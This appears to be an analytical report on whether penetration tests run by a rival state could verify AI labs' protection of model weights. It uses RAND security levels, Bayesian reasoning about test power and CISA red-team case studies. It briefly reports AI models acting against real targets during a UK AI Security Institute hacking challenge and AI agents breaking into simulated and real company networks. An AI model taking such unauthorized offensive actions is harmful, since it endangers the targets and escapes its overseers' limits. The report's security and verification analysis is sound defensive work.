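# Penetration tests by a foreign state as evidence about AI lab security

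## The proposal: checking a rival's AI labs by attacking them

A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a computer system or a building to learn how well its owners defend it. Banks and government departments routinely commission such tests. Suppose that two governments have promised each other to protect the most advanced AI models developed in their countries from theft, but neither much trusts the other. Each could let the other attack its AI companies under agreed rules. If the attackers reached the models, that would cast serious doubt on the promise, while a failed attack would make it somewhat more credible.

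The state that runs such a test is the verifying state, and the state whose companies it attacks is the tested state. A lab here means a company or institute that develops frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time), together with its offices, networks and data centers. A lab most needs to guard its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

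### Why a state would care about another's security

A model's weights are a set of files that cost a great deal to produce. RAND (2024), an American research organization, studied how to protect them and cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, which is about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but may be able to infer it from the weights. After that, nobody can restrict or monitor what the thief does with the model.

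A foreign government would worry about the loss of control, because many of a lab's safeguards sit outside the weights. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 to invited organizations and Claude Fable 5 to the general public. The two have identical weights, but Fable 5 has more filters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is on the company's account of its own risks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. The usual safeguards were off, and the institute deliberately gave the models internet access. In ten of the runs the models acted against real targets, and Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions.

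Governments have noticed. Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to China's critical infrastructure, as Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reported. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. But at least Beijing knows who holds these models and can complain to Washington about them. It could do neither if a criminal gang or some third government had quietly made a copy. A theft would also undermine almost any agreement about AI that the two countries might reach, because limits on what the labs may train or release do not bind whoever stole the result. The danger is not hypothetical: by 2024, as RAND noted, a leading model had already leaked beyond recall at least once, and perhaps twice. (A lab that publishes its weights has nothing left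 to guard, so a promise of this kind concerns only the models that a lab keeps to itself.)

The obvious problem is that the state testing the labs is also one of the most likely to steal from them. In December 2026 American officials suspected hackers tied to China of breaking into networks that the CIA and FBI use, according to a New York Times story summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*; China has historically denied such allegations. Beijing presumably distrusts the American services just as much. Each government would probably like its rival's labs to be secure against everyone except itself. No lab can be secured that way, so a government that signs such an agreement has to decide that it fears theft by others more than it values the chance to steal.

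### How a penetration test works

The attackers in a test are called the red team, and they may be people, AI agents or both. The AI industry also uses "red-teaming" to mean trying to get a model to misbehave, a separate activity that gives no evidence about whether the weights are secure.

Before the attack, the two sides write rules of engagement. These set which systems the red team may attack, how and when it may attack them, where it must stop, what signal halts the exercise, and how it reports its findings. On the tested side, only a small control team knows about the test and can call it off. The ordinary defenders have to detect the intrusion themselves, as they would a real one. In purple teaming, attackers and defenders work together openly. The defenders learn more this way, but the exercise doesn't show whether they would have detected a real attacker.

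A red team can do all this without touching the real weights. The organizers can place a stand-in file, called a flag, in the network, have the lab guard it in the same way as the weights, and treat its capture as success. They can also start the red team inside the network, which is called a granted foothold. This saves weeks or months of work, but it assumes that a patient intruder would eventually have found a way in.

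An auditor checks whether a lab has the defenses it claims to have, while a red team tests whether those defenses hold up against someone trying to get around them. The red team's evidence is more direct but lopsided, because a captured flag proves that a way in exists, while an uncaptured one proves less. How much less depends on the test power, which is the chance that a test succeeds if the lab is open to a top-tier attacker. A top-tier attacker is one of the most capable state services, with the lab as its top priority.

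### Five levels of security and five classes of attacker

Most discussion of how well labs guard their model weights uses a scale from a 2024 RAND study. The study is based on interviews with 32 experts, including fourteen senior staff members of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It sorts hacking operations into five classes by resources and skill, lists the known methods of obtaining model weights, and estimates how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with each method. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A lab at a given level can probably withstand attackers of the matching class.

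| Level | Attacks that it should withstand | Rough size of such an operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional, opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people from various professions, a year, up to $10 million |
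| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state services | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The bottom row describes the top-tier attacker. RAND credits it with skills years ahead of anything publicly known and with infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades. It can also draw on the state's other powers, such as legal cover and intercepting communications. It presumably has a good stock of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them.

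The cost of an operation rises steeply from row to row. An operation of the fifth class may cost a hundred times as much as one of the fourth, and a thousand times as much as one of the third. An agreement between states would need to aim for at least SL4, since the first three levels are not designed to stop governments. Only SL5 would keep out the world's best intelligence services when they are trying their hardest, and no lab can reach it today. In announcing the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) cited RAND's judgment that protection this strong is not currently possible.

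RAND describes the scale's classes as thresholds along a continuum, so a real operation may fall anywhere between two of them. The estimates of what each attacker could do are rounded averages of expert opinion, not results from actual break-ins at labs, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. Rating a lab at SL3 is therefore an informed guess that a certain set of defenses would stop a certain sort of attacker, and a penetration test is one of the few ways to check that guess.

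### Where the labs stand in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters, in an account carried by The Jerusalem Post, said it could not verify the claim. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has examined how well both labs protect themselves, told the Financial Times on the record that the two labs were "not even fully at Rand SL-3." That level is far below what it takes to stop a state like China.

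Anthropic disputed the assessments, objecting that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The objection is fair as a point about method. An outside assessor can miss defenses that a company does not advertise, but can just as easily miss weaknesses.

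In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic explicitly said that its current protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel chains of zero-days. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the bar of protecting against such attackers, according to ai.rud.is. The dispute is therefore about whether a lab can reliably keep out a well-organized gang, since neither side claims that it could keep out a determined state.

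Anthropic calls its present protections ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). This level is on the company's own scale and is not the same as SL3, though the two have similar targets. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3, it described more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. One control requires two people to approve any access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the computers where the weights are stored. Because a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, stealing them at that speed would take long enough to give the defenders time to notice.

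A foreign government could not settle the matter by reading what the labs publish. In the August report, Anthropic lists ten of its controls, but the public version blacks out caveats on six of them, and ai.rud.is points out that readers cannot tell which six. The company has good reason to hide the caveats, because publishing them would help thieves. But a state trying to verify the lab's security would know only that more than half of the listed defenses have some weakness it cannot identify.

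Meanwhile, outsiders have been getting into the labs' systems. Researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a Claude model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #192* that a red team also used flaws in other companies' products to reach the Slack workspace where Anthropic's staff talk and work. Getting into a company's chat is much less serious than copying its weights, and these incidents don't prove that the weights are easy to steal. But an intelligence service with a thousand people and a billion dollars would start from a better position than three researchers in India.

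The labs say they are working on their security. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. It has also built prototypes of a research environment cut off from outside networks, mostly to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and gave less attention to the physical security that isolation would require. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years; by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. It still says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. But in the same roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, several months before the target date for the security improvements.

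The drawbacks of better security affect whether a promise to provide it would hold. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reported that the measures Rosen named could all slow the development of models: isolation from external networks, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees. A lab that skips such measures gets ahead of one that adopts them, and its government gains too, at least until somebody steals the model. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more." If two states agreed on such a requirement, both would be tempted to let their labs ignore it, so each has good reason to want something firmer than the other's assurance.

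### From domestic testing to testing between states

The idea that a government should check AI labs by attacking them is already in print, but the attacker there is the lab's own government. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketches three that would suit AI. Under the strictest, Congress would require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, including goals for protection against states, and a new institute within the Department of Commerce would enforce the standards. Its means of checking would include audits, in-person inspections, quarterly risk reports, protection for whistleblowers and "independent government penetration testing."

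The two milder systems rely on vulnerability scans and periodic audits by a third party instead of government attackers. One would authorize developers to sell to federal agencies, and the other would be a certification scheme run by the industry. A fourth option has no compulsory standards but would give willing labs wider access to government penetration testing as a service.

Mitch and colleagues expect the strict system to provide the most security but also to place the heaviest burden on the industry. A lab might prefer the voluntary version because, under the strict one, the government that finds a security hole can also order repairs, impose penalties, suspend the lab's operations or tell the public. Even a friendly red team may disrupt work, and it leaves with a detailed record of the lab's weaknesses that an attacker would have reason to steal.

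The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes less far. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. They should check their defenses through methods such as external security reviews and red-teaming, but the code does not call for a government, let alone a foreign one, to carry out the attack.

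Research on verifying international AI agreements has touched on this subject. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that another party must be able to verify how securely a state's labs keep their weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail how states could check each other's large-scale AI development and deployment, but leaves the general cybersecurity of companies out of scope.

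There appears to be no published treaty proposal in which one state attacks another's AI labs, with permission, to test their security. The idea extends a method that RAND's researchers suggested for domestic use to a need that the literature on treaties has identified but mostly not addressed. An American agency that finds a vulnerability in an American lab has strong reasons to want it fixed, but a Chinese agency that finds the same vulnerability might prefer to keep it secret, as might an American agency testing a Chinese lab. Unlike a foreign intelligence service, a domestic tester also answers to the same courts as the lab. Without special permission, the foreign service's attack would normally be a crime in the country where the lab is.

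## What a successful test and a failed test each show

One successful test, in which the red team captures the flag, is nearly conclusive evidence that the lab is vulnerable. The verifying state learns surprisingly little about the lab's security if the team runs out of time, at least when it is the sort of team that a state is likely to send.

### Why observation cannot show that a lab is secure

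*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) examines what evidence can show about computer security in general. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, takes security to mean that certain bad outcomes will not happen. Such an outcome shows that the system was insecure, but if none has happened so far, the system may be secure or may have a flaw that nobody has found yet. Waiting longer doesn't settle the question, because the claim is always about the future. Herley has used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't show that the password is safe.

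Observation cannot refute a claim that a defense is necessary for security, even if the claim is false. Suppose an expert says that a lab cannot be secure unless it cuts its research computers off from the internet. To prove the expert wrong, someone would have to find a lab that is secure without doing so, but nobody can recognize a secure lab by observing it. It would be just as impossible to refute a claim that an irrelevant measure, such as a staff dress code, is necessary. However, a single break-in at an isolated lab would refute the claim that isolation is *sufficient*.

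A red team can show that a lab's defenses are insufficient, but not that any of them is unnecessary. After every successful test, the verifying state can demand another defense, and no later test will justify dropping one. Herley writes that the response to new information can only "ratchet upward." A state that wants to slow its rival's labs could use the growing list of required defenses to do so.

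The list is also in no particular order. In a survey that Herley cites, 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice to ordinary users was important. Meeting all the demands may even be impossible. Herley gives the example of the rule to use a different password for every account. Someone who followed it for a hundred accounts, with reasonably random passwords, would have to memorize the equivalent of the first 1,362 decimal places of pi.

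The two states could try to avoid the problem by defining security as meeting an agreed list of goals, such as requiring two people to approve any access to the weights. An inspector could then test the claim that a lab is secure by checking whether it meets each goal. But the goals are useful only if they keep thieves out. If a thief gets in anyway, the two states will add another goal, because their aim was always to prevent theft.

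A mathematical proof that a system has no flaws would be better evidence than a test, but every proof rests on assumptions. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Researchers proved that seL4 keeps secrets confidential, but the proof did not cover timing. It therefore did not rule out Spectre, an attack that appeared four years later and infers secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes to do its work.

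Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a claim should hold. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague a condition, because nobody can ever show that an attacker was motivated enough. In an interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, Herley (2017) similarly advised company managers to try to describe the evidence that would convince them that they are wrong.

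A promise that a lab is "secure against foreign states" is too vague for a test to refute. The tested state could instead promise that fifty skilled people with six months, $5 million and an ordinary employee's account will not reach the flag. If a team with those resources fails, the promise has survived a test that could have refuted it. But the verifying state cares most about whether the lab could withstand a thousand people with a billion dollars, which this test doesn't show.

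Even with the conditions written down, the two sides may argue about the result. Herley and van Oorschot note in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that people can disagree about what counts as a refutation. They give the old example of the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge. Finding a Scotsman who does won't refute it, because the speaker can always reply that he isn't a true Scotsman. Similarly, a government whose lab has just been breached will be tempted to reply that no *realistic* attacker would have used that method. The two sides will find it much easier to agree on what is realistic before the test.

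### The burden of proof between states

Arms control has a version of the same problem, which *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, much as it can prove that it has nuclear weapons by detonating one. Proving that it lacks the capability is much harder, and the other side may want a lot of evidence of various kinds before believing it. The claim that there is no way into a state's labs is also a negative one, so it is hard to prove in the same way.

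Harack and colleagues write that inspectors concentrate on what the other side has declared, because the declarations are limited in number and each is a concrete claim. Inspectors also look for things the declarations leave out. Sometimes they know roughly how much computing power a country has and can account for most of it, which leaves little for secret projects.

Declarations should work well for security. A lab can list every place where it keeps its weights, the red team can attack those places, and somebody can search for copies the lab forgot to list. But nobody knows how many ways into a network there are, so a lab that has closed forty of them cannot say how many are left.

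Testers have the same difficulty with a single piece of software. They see only some of what it can do, so, as Böhme points out, they can show that it has a flaw but never that it has none. Engineers ran automated tests for years on Suricata, an intrusion detection program, and missed a one-line error that could have let an attacker disable it. Someone eventually found the error by reading the code. In 2024 a single contestant at a hacking competition, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge, even though Google employs a red team reputed to be the best in the world.

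### A worked example

A failed attack is evidence that the lab is secure, though not proof. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much more confident it should make us. The calculation uses three numbers, and the ones here are illustrative.

Suppose that, before the test, there is a 30% chance that the lab can withstand top-tier attackers. This prior is generous, since RAND judges that no lab can do so yet. Suppose also that a lab this secure has a 99% chance of defeating the red team. The remaining 1% allows for flukes, such as a flag that the lab guarded less carefully than the real weights. The test power, which is the red team's chance of success at a lab that top-tier attackers could breach, starts at 20% because a real red team has far less time, money and secret equipment than the attacker it stands in for.

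Now imagine 1,000 such labs. Of these, 300 would withstand a top-tier attacker and 700 would not. The red team attacks them all:

- It fails at 99% of the 300 strong labs, which is 297, and gets into the other 3.
- It fails at 80% of the 700 open labs, which is 560, and gets into the other 140.

The red team has failed at 857 labs, of which 297 are strong. A failed attack therefore raises the probability that a lab is strong only slightly, from 30% to 297/857, or 35%. The red team has succeeded at 143 labs, of which only 3 are strong, so a successful attack lowers the probability to 3/143, or 2%.

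The general formula for a failed attack, with w for the test power, is:

0.30 × 0.99 / (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × (1 − w))

A more powerful test gives these results:

| Test power | Failed attacks at strong labs | Failed attacks at open labs | Probability that a lab is strong after a failed attack | The same after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 297 | 560 | 35% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 297 | 350 | 46% | 0.8% |
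| 0.9 | 297 | 70 | 81% | 0.5% |

A successful attack shows that the lab is insecure, whatever the test's power, meaning the chance that the attack would succeed against an insecure lab. A failed attack is only weak evidence that the lab is secure unless the power is high. If the verifying state initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the lab is secure, the test would need a power of about 95% for a single failed attack to raise that to 90%. If the state starts at 5%, which is arguably closer to the present situation, a failed attack raises the probability to 6% at a power of 20% and to 34% at a power of 90%.

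The two governments will also disagree about the power, because nobody can observe it directly. The tested state will say that the red team was superb. Suppose the verifying state doesn't know, and thinks it equally likely that the power was 0.2 or 0.9. With the original prior of 30%, a failed attack then raises the probability that the lab is strong to 49%, but it also raises the probability that the red team was weak (power 0.2) from 50% to 70%.

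### Repeating the test

The verifying state would have to repeat a weak test many times to make up for its low power. Suppose that five red teams, each with a power of 0.2, attack the lab independently and all fail. A strong lab defeats all five with probability 0.99^5, or 95%, and an open lab does so with probability 0.8^5, or 33%. Of the 1,000 labs, about 285 strong ones and 229 open ones would come through, so even after five expensive tests, the probability that such a lab is strong is only 285/514, or 55%. It would take about fourteen failed attacks to cancel out the evidence from one successful attack, assuming that the lab had changed nothing in the meantime.

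This was the favorable case because it assumed that the tests were independent. If one team comes back four times with the same tools, and those tools cannot exploit the lab's weak point, the team will fail every time for the same reason. In the extreme case, the later attempts add no evidence and the probability stays at 35%. To get anything like independent tests, the verifying state would have to vary the people, the tools and the starting points.

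Earlier attempts can also help later ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model took advantage of a different model's earlier progress against the same target. Similarly, if one red team leaves a way into a system, the next team's success is partly a result of the first team's poor cleanup.

Another way to read a run of failures does without the prior. Suppose that each attempt has the same unknown chance p of succeeding, and that the attempts are independent. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p) to the power n. The verifying state can then ask how large p could be before such a run of bad luck became implausible, taking less than 5% as implausible. For ten attempts:

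- Set (1 − p) to the power 10 equal to 0.05.
- Take the tenth root of both sides, which gives 1 − p = 0.74.
- So p = 0.26.

If all ten attempts fail, the test rules out, with 95% confidence, only a success rate above 26%. Statisticians approximate this bound as 3/n, where n is the number of attempts, which gives 30% for ten attempts and becomes more accurate as n grows. A hundred failures with no successes lower the bound to about 3%, and getting it below 1% takes about 300. No government will let a rival's human hackers attack its labs 300 times, but AI agents could make that many attempts cheaply, especially against a copy of the network.

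But even 300 attempts would bound only the success rate of attackers like those who made them. For example, the UK AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberate way in, and set three OpenAI models to attack it. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. Another hundred failures by GPT-5.6 Sol would have tightened the bound on that model's success rate without helping the institute predict how the newer models would perform.

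The bound may not hold even for the same attacker under better conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute acknowledged GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger computing budget or different prompting. The institute also called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

When AI agents do the attacking, a failed test goes out of date quickly. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same challenges against real software and hardware. On those rated hard, the success rate rose from 17% with Sol to 39% with Astra, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. A lab that had defeated a red team using the older model would be unwise to assume it could defeat one using the newer model.

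According to guidance on Cybertzar, a cybersecurity website, a well-scoped penetration test can give confidence that the tested components had no common or publicly known vulnerabilities at the time. A top-tier attacker could still exploit a vulnerability that isn't publicly known, target a component that wasn't tested, or attack at a different time.

### What a success leaves open

A successful test is much stronger evidence than a failed one, but the verifying state can read too much into it as well, because the red team may have had help. In the Zero Energy test, a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They still had no passwords, but Thesis9 explains that they effectively started in the position of an attacker who had already gained a foothold. The test therefore shows what the models can do from that position, but not whether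 they could have reached it. The institute plans to test these separately in its next version, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

Giving the red team a foothold makes a successful test weaker evidence that the lab is weak, and a failed test stronger evidence that it is strong. Suppose the foothold raises the chance of breaching a weak lab from 20% to 50%, but also raises the chance of breaching a strong lab from 1% to 10%, because the red team starts somewhere a real attacker would rarely reach. The probability that the lab is strong is then 8% instead of 2% after a success, and 44% instead of 35% after a failure. This seems worthwhile for the verifying state, because a success is still strong evidence that the lab is weak.

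A successful test may also exploit a flaw that the lab fixes the next day. The AI Security Institute, for example, spent two weeks using several AI models to look for configuration errors in a trial version of its own research platform. Staff found and fixed several, including a serious one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A week later, the platform was probably safer than most platforms that nobody had examined.

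A captured flag shows that the lab was vulnerable when the red team attacked. Whether it still is depends on the kind of flaw the red team used. An engineer can correct a forgotten setting in an afternoon, but a habit of giving too many people access takes much longer to change. Böhme recommends that after each break-in, defenders fix the flaw, work out why their methods missed it, improve those methods to catch every flaw of that kind, and then invite the next attack. A verifying state would have good reason to ask which of these steps the lab had taken, and to attack again.

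The third difficulty arises if every lab fails the test. This is quite likely at present, because a really powerful red team would get into all of them. The verifying state would then have confirmed what it already believed, but it wouldn't know which labs were nearly secure enough and which were easy to break into. The two governments also couldn't tell whether one side was keeping its promise better than the other. People who test the hacking abilities of AI models are running into a similar problem. RAND suggests that the standard exercises, in which the model attacks a passive target, may be close to saturation, meaning that the best models solve nearly everything and the score no longer distinguishes between them.

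### Time, cost and detection

Testers should record how long the red team took and how much it spent, as well as whether it succeeded. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both had perfect scores on the runs they completed, so a pass or fail result couldn't distinguish them. But GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly better at breaking in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that it typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, whereas GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

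The institute compared attackers on a single network. A verifying state could instead send the same red team against several labs. A lab breached after five months and one breached in a weekend would both have failed the test, but a sensible government would treat them differently. The comparison is fair only if the team has the same budget, starting position and tools each time. Even then, the team will have learned something from the first lab that it can use on the second.

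The organizers can also set targets of graded difficulty. Irregular sorts its challenges into easy, medium, hard and elite. Neither of the two OpenAI models solved an elite challenge, so a test of only elite challenges would have given them the same score. On easy challenges, the success rate rose from 14% for one model to 63% for the other. In a test of a lab, the organizers could place one flag in the staff's chat system, another in the source code and a third beside the weights. Even if the red team failed to reach the third flag, the verifying state would learn how close it came.

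Perhaps the most useful thing to record is whether the defenders noticed. Take the failed attack at a power of 0.2, which left the probability at 35%. Suppose that strong labs notice and stop the red team in 90% of all tests, while open labs do so in only 40%. The 857 failed attacks now divide as follows:

| How the attack failed | Strong labs | Open labs | Probability that the lab is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
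| The defenders noticed and stopped it | 270 | 280 | 49% |
| The red team ran out of time unnoticed | 27 | 280 | 9% |

Both rows would count as a failed attack, but they support opposite conclusions. If the defenders catch the red team, the verifying state has reason to be considerably more confident than before. If the red team goes unnoticed for six months but doesn't find the flag, the state should be much less confident than the 30% it began with, because the same team might well have succeeded with more time, and a real intruder has more time.

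Detection is especially important for model weights, because copying such large files takes time and defenders who notice can stop the transfer. A test without defenders can't show whether they would notice in time. Zero Energy had automatic controls but no security staff watching, so, as Thesis9 points out, it could not show whether the models would have avoided detection on a live network. RAND urges that tests of AI hacking include active defenders.

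### Does it help to measure security by cost?

Many practitioners would object to treating labs as either strong or open, as the argument so far has mostly done. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, criticizes the popular saying that attackers need just one vulnerability while defenders have to be perfect. By that standard every large system is insecure, and defenders may as well give up. Skilled defenders ask what it would cost to break in, what skills it would take and how much the loot is worth, and they consider themselves to be winning if the attack costs more than the attacker would gain. With monitoring, it is even the attacker who has to be perfect, because a single mistake could reveal an intruder who needs to stay hidden.

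In the early 1990s Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, and several colleagues proposed a way to turn this attitude into a measurement. Just as engineers measure the average time a machine runs before it fails, security analysts could measure the average effort attackers need to break in.

Stuart Schechter, a computer scientist, later proposed using a market to estimate the cost of breaking into a system. The owner offers a reward for a way to break in, and if nobody claims it, breaking in presumably costs more than the reward. Böhme, drawing on this work, describes a standing reward as an economic guarantee that the system is at least as secure as the sum on offer. Brokers have paid $2.5 million to $3 million for a method of gaining complete and lasting control of a phone. When a new broker offered $20 million, a senior security official at Google took it as a good sign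 that the phones' defenses were improving.

Measuring cost partly answers Herley. It replaces a claim about the whole future with one about a stated budget, which a test can refute. A failed test then also provides useful information about the lab, such as "This team spent $5 million and didn't reach the flag," which the verifying state can compare with results from other labs. Gaynor thinks red teams are the right way to get such figures, because developers tend to overestimate how hard it is to get past their defenses.

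But the figure is uncertain. One team's failure with $5 million shows only that this amount isn't always enough, and the next team might succeed with half as much. An unclaimed reward is good evidence of security only if the people who could claim it would rather have the money than keep their method. An intelligence service that had found a way to steal a rival's model weights would be unlikely to sell it for $20 million.

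Costs also depend on the attacker. An intelligence service that already has a good stock of zero-days may pay little for its next break-in. Costs fall over time, too. The price of getting through Zero Energy dropped by more than half from one model to its successor.

Gaynor's criterion also requires that the attack cost more than the weights are worth. A lab may be able to achieve that against a criminal gang, but a government that regards frontier AI as a matter of national power could value the weights at more than any lab can make the attack cost. Gaynor warns about this sort of mistake. A defender who plans for amateurs and then faces the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, will fare badly, even though its calculations may have looked rigorous and shown that its security was adequate.

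RAND's scale gives a rough idea of how much a failed test shows. A state could afford to give its red team the budget of an SL3 or SL4 attacker. If that team fails to break in, especially because the defenders caught it, the failure is fairly good evidence that the lab can withstand attackers with similar budgets. But no government will spend as much on a test as an SL5 attacker might spend on a theft, so the verifying state must still extrapolate from a much smaller effort to the attackers that matter most.

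### The intruder who is already inside

Even a detailed test result doesn't show whether someone has already broken in. It shows whether the red team could get in during the weeks it had. If the red team fails, an earlier thief may still have used a hole that the lab has since closed, or an employee may have copied the model weights before the rules became stricter. If the red team succeeds, an earlier theft is more likely, since others could have used the same route, but the test doesn't show that anyone did.

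A red team might stumble on traces of another intruder, but it isn't looking for them, and a careful intruder leaves few. Finding them takes a separate search through the lab's records and computers. A government would probably be even less willing to let a rival do this than to let it attack, because the searchers would see much that has nothing to do with the agreement. Harack and colleagues describe the same tension in nuclear inspections, where inspectors who visit a military base to count weapons may also learn where the base is vulnerable.

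## What comparable tests have found

The calculations above used invented numbers for how often a red team succeeds and how often the defenders notice. Nobody has published such figures for AI labs, but governments have staged attacks on their own agencies, military commands and power plants for years and have reported some of the results. Red teams nearly always succeed in the published tests of ordinary computer networks, but seldom in mock assaults on nuclear plants. Foreign teams have also worked at other countries' sensitive sites by invitation, though apparently no country has invited a rival's team to attack systems in use.

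### American agencies and utilities

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks in the United States, runs red-team tests and publishes accounts of some of them. The most instructive one lasted about eight months in 2023 and targeted a large federal civilian agency that CISA does not name. For the first five months, the red team imitated a foreign state's hackers, and the agency's defenders did not know about the test. The two sides then worked together openly for the last three months.

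The red team got into one part of the network through a publicly known flaw that the agency had left unfixed for three months. It took full control of that part but could not get any further from there. Meanwhile, it tricked an employee into opening a malicious file, which led to control of the agency's main network, including its most sensitive servers. None of the servers it reached had noticeable extra protection. The team then got into a separate organization's network that was linked to the agency's. CISA says ordinary audits rarely cover such links, partly because of legal agreements and questions of ownership. An AI lab has comparable links to its suppliers, so a test limited to the lab's own property could miss the easiest way in.

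Once the red team had met its main goals, it switched to cruder tools, hoping somebody would notice, but nobody raised the alarm. A bug in one of the team's programs sent 8 gigabytes of traffic through the network in one afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it. After five months the security center had not asked CISA about any suspicious event, so the team announced itself. Eight gigabytes is small compared with a frontier model's weights, but a thief who moved that much every day for five months would have about 1.2 terabytes.

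CISA's summary says that the defenders never detected the red team in those five months, but the tested agency's software had caught several of the team's tools, including the first malicious file. Staff did not always read the alerts. Some system administrators had spent weeks looking into odd behavior on their servers without telling the security center, and the red team watched them search and moved its access elsewhere. Anyone recording whether defenders noticed an attack therefore has to decide in advance what counts as noticing, and an alert that nobody reads probably shouldn't count.

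CISA found another reason for the failure. The defenders were used to catching their agency's in-house red teams, which relied on particular methods, and an unfamiliar team with different methods got past nearly all of their detection rules. An AI lab that regularly catches its own red team may likewise have learned mostly to detect that team's methods. This is a good argument for bringing in outside testers, and few would be less familiar to a lab than a foreign service.

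The agency was also slow to act on what it learned. The few insiders who knew of the test heard about the unfixed flaw soon after the red team used it, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available fix and did not investigate the affected servers thoroughly. Ready-made code for exploiting the flaw became public about two weeks after the team got in. CISA learned that an unknown third party had exploited it too, although the advisory does not make clear whether that happened at this agency. The agency did much better after the test, when it removed more than 30% of the accounts its software used to log in and rebuilt whole clusters of servers from scratch.

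In an earlier test, the red team ran out of time without being noticed, much like a case that the worked example treated as hypothetical. A large infrastructure organization with several sites, which CISA (2023) credited with "a mature cyber posture," asked for the assessment in 2022. The red team spread from site to site and reached computers next to the organization's sensitive business systems. A request for a second proof of identity kept it out of one of those systems, and the test ended before it could carry out a workable plan to enter another. According to CISA, the organization noticed none of this, even when the team tried to provoke a response. If the flag had been in either of those two systems, the official result would have been a failed attack.

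CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test of another infrastructure organization, again at its own request. The red team got in through a tool that an outside firm had left behind after a previous security assessment, according to WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), written for water utilities. The team then took over the organization's network. The defenders found traces of the early activity but did not act on them promptly. One red team's poor cleanup may therefore help the next intruder, so a state whose labs had been tested would have good reason to search them carefully after the testers left.

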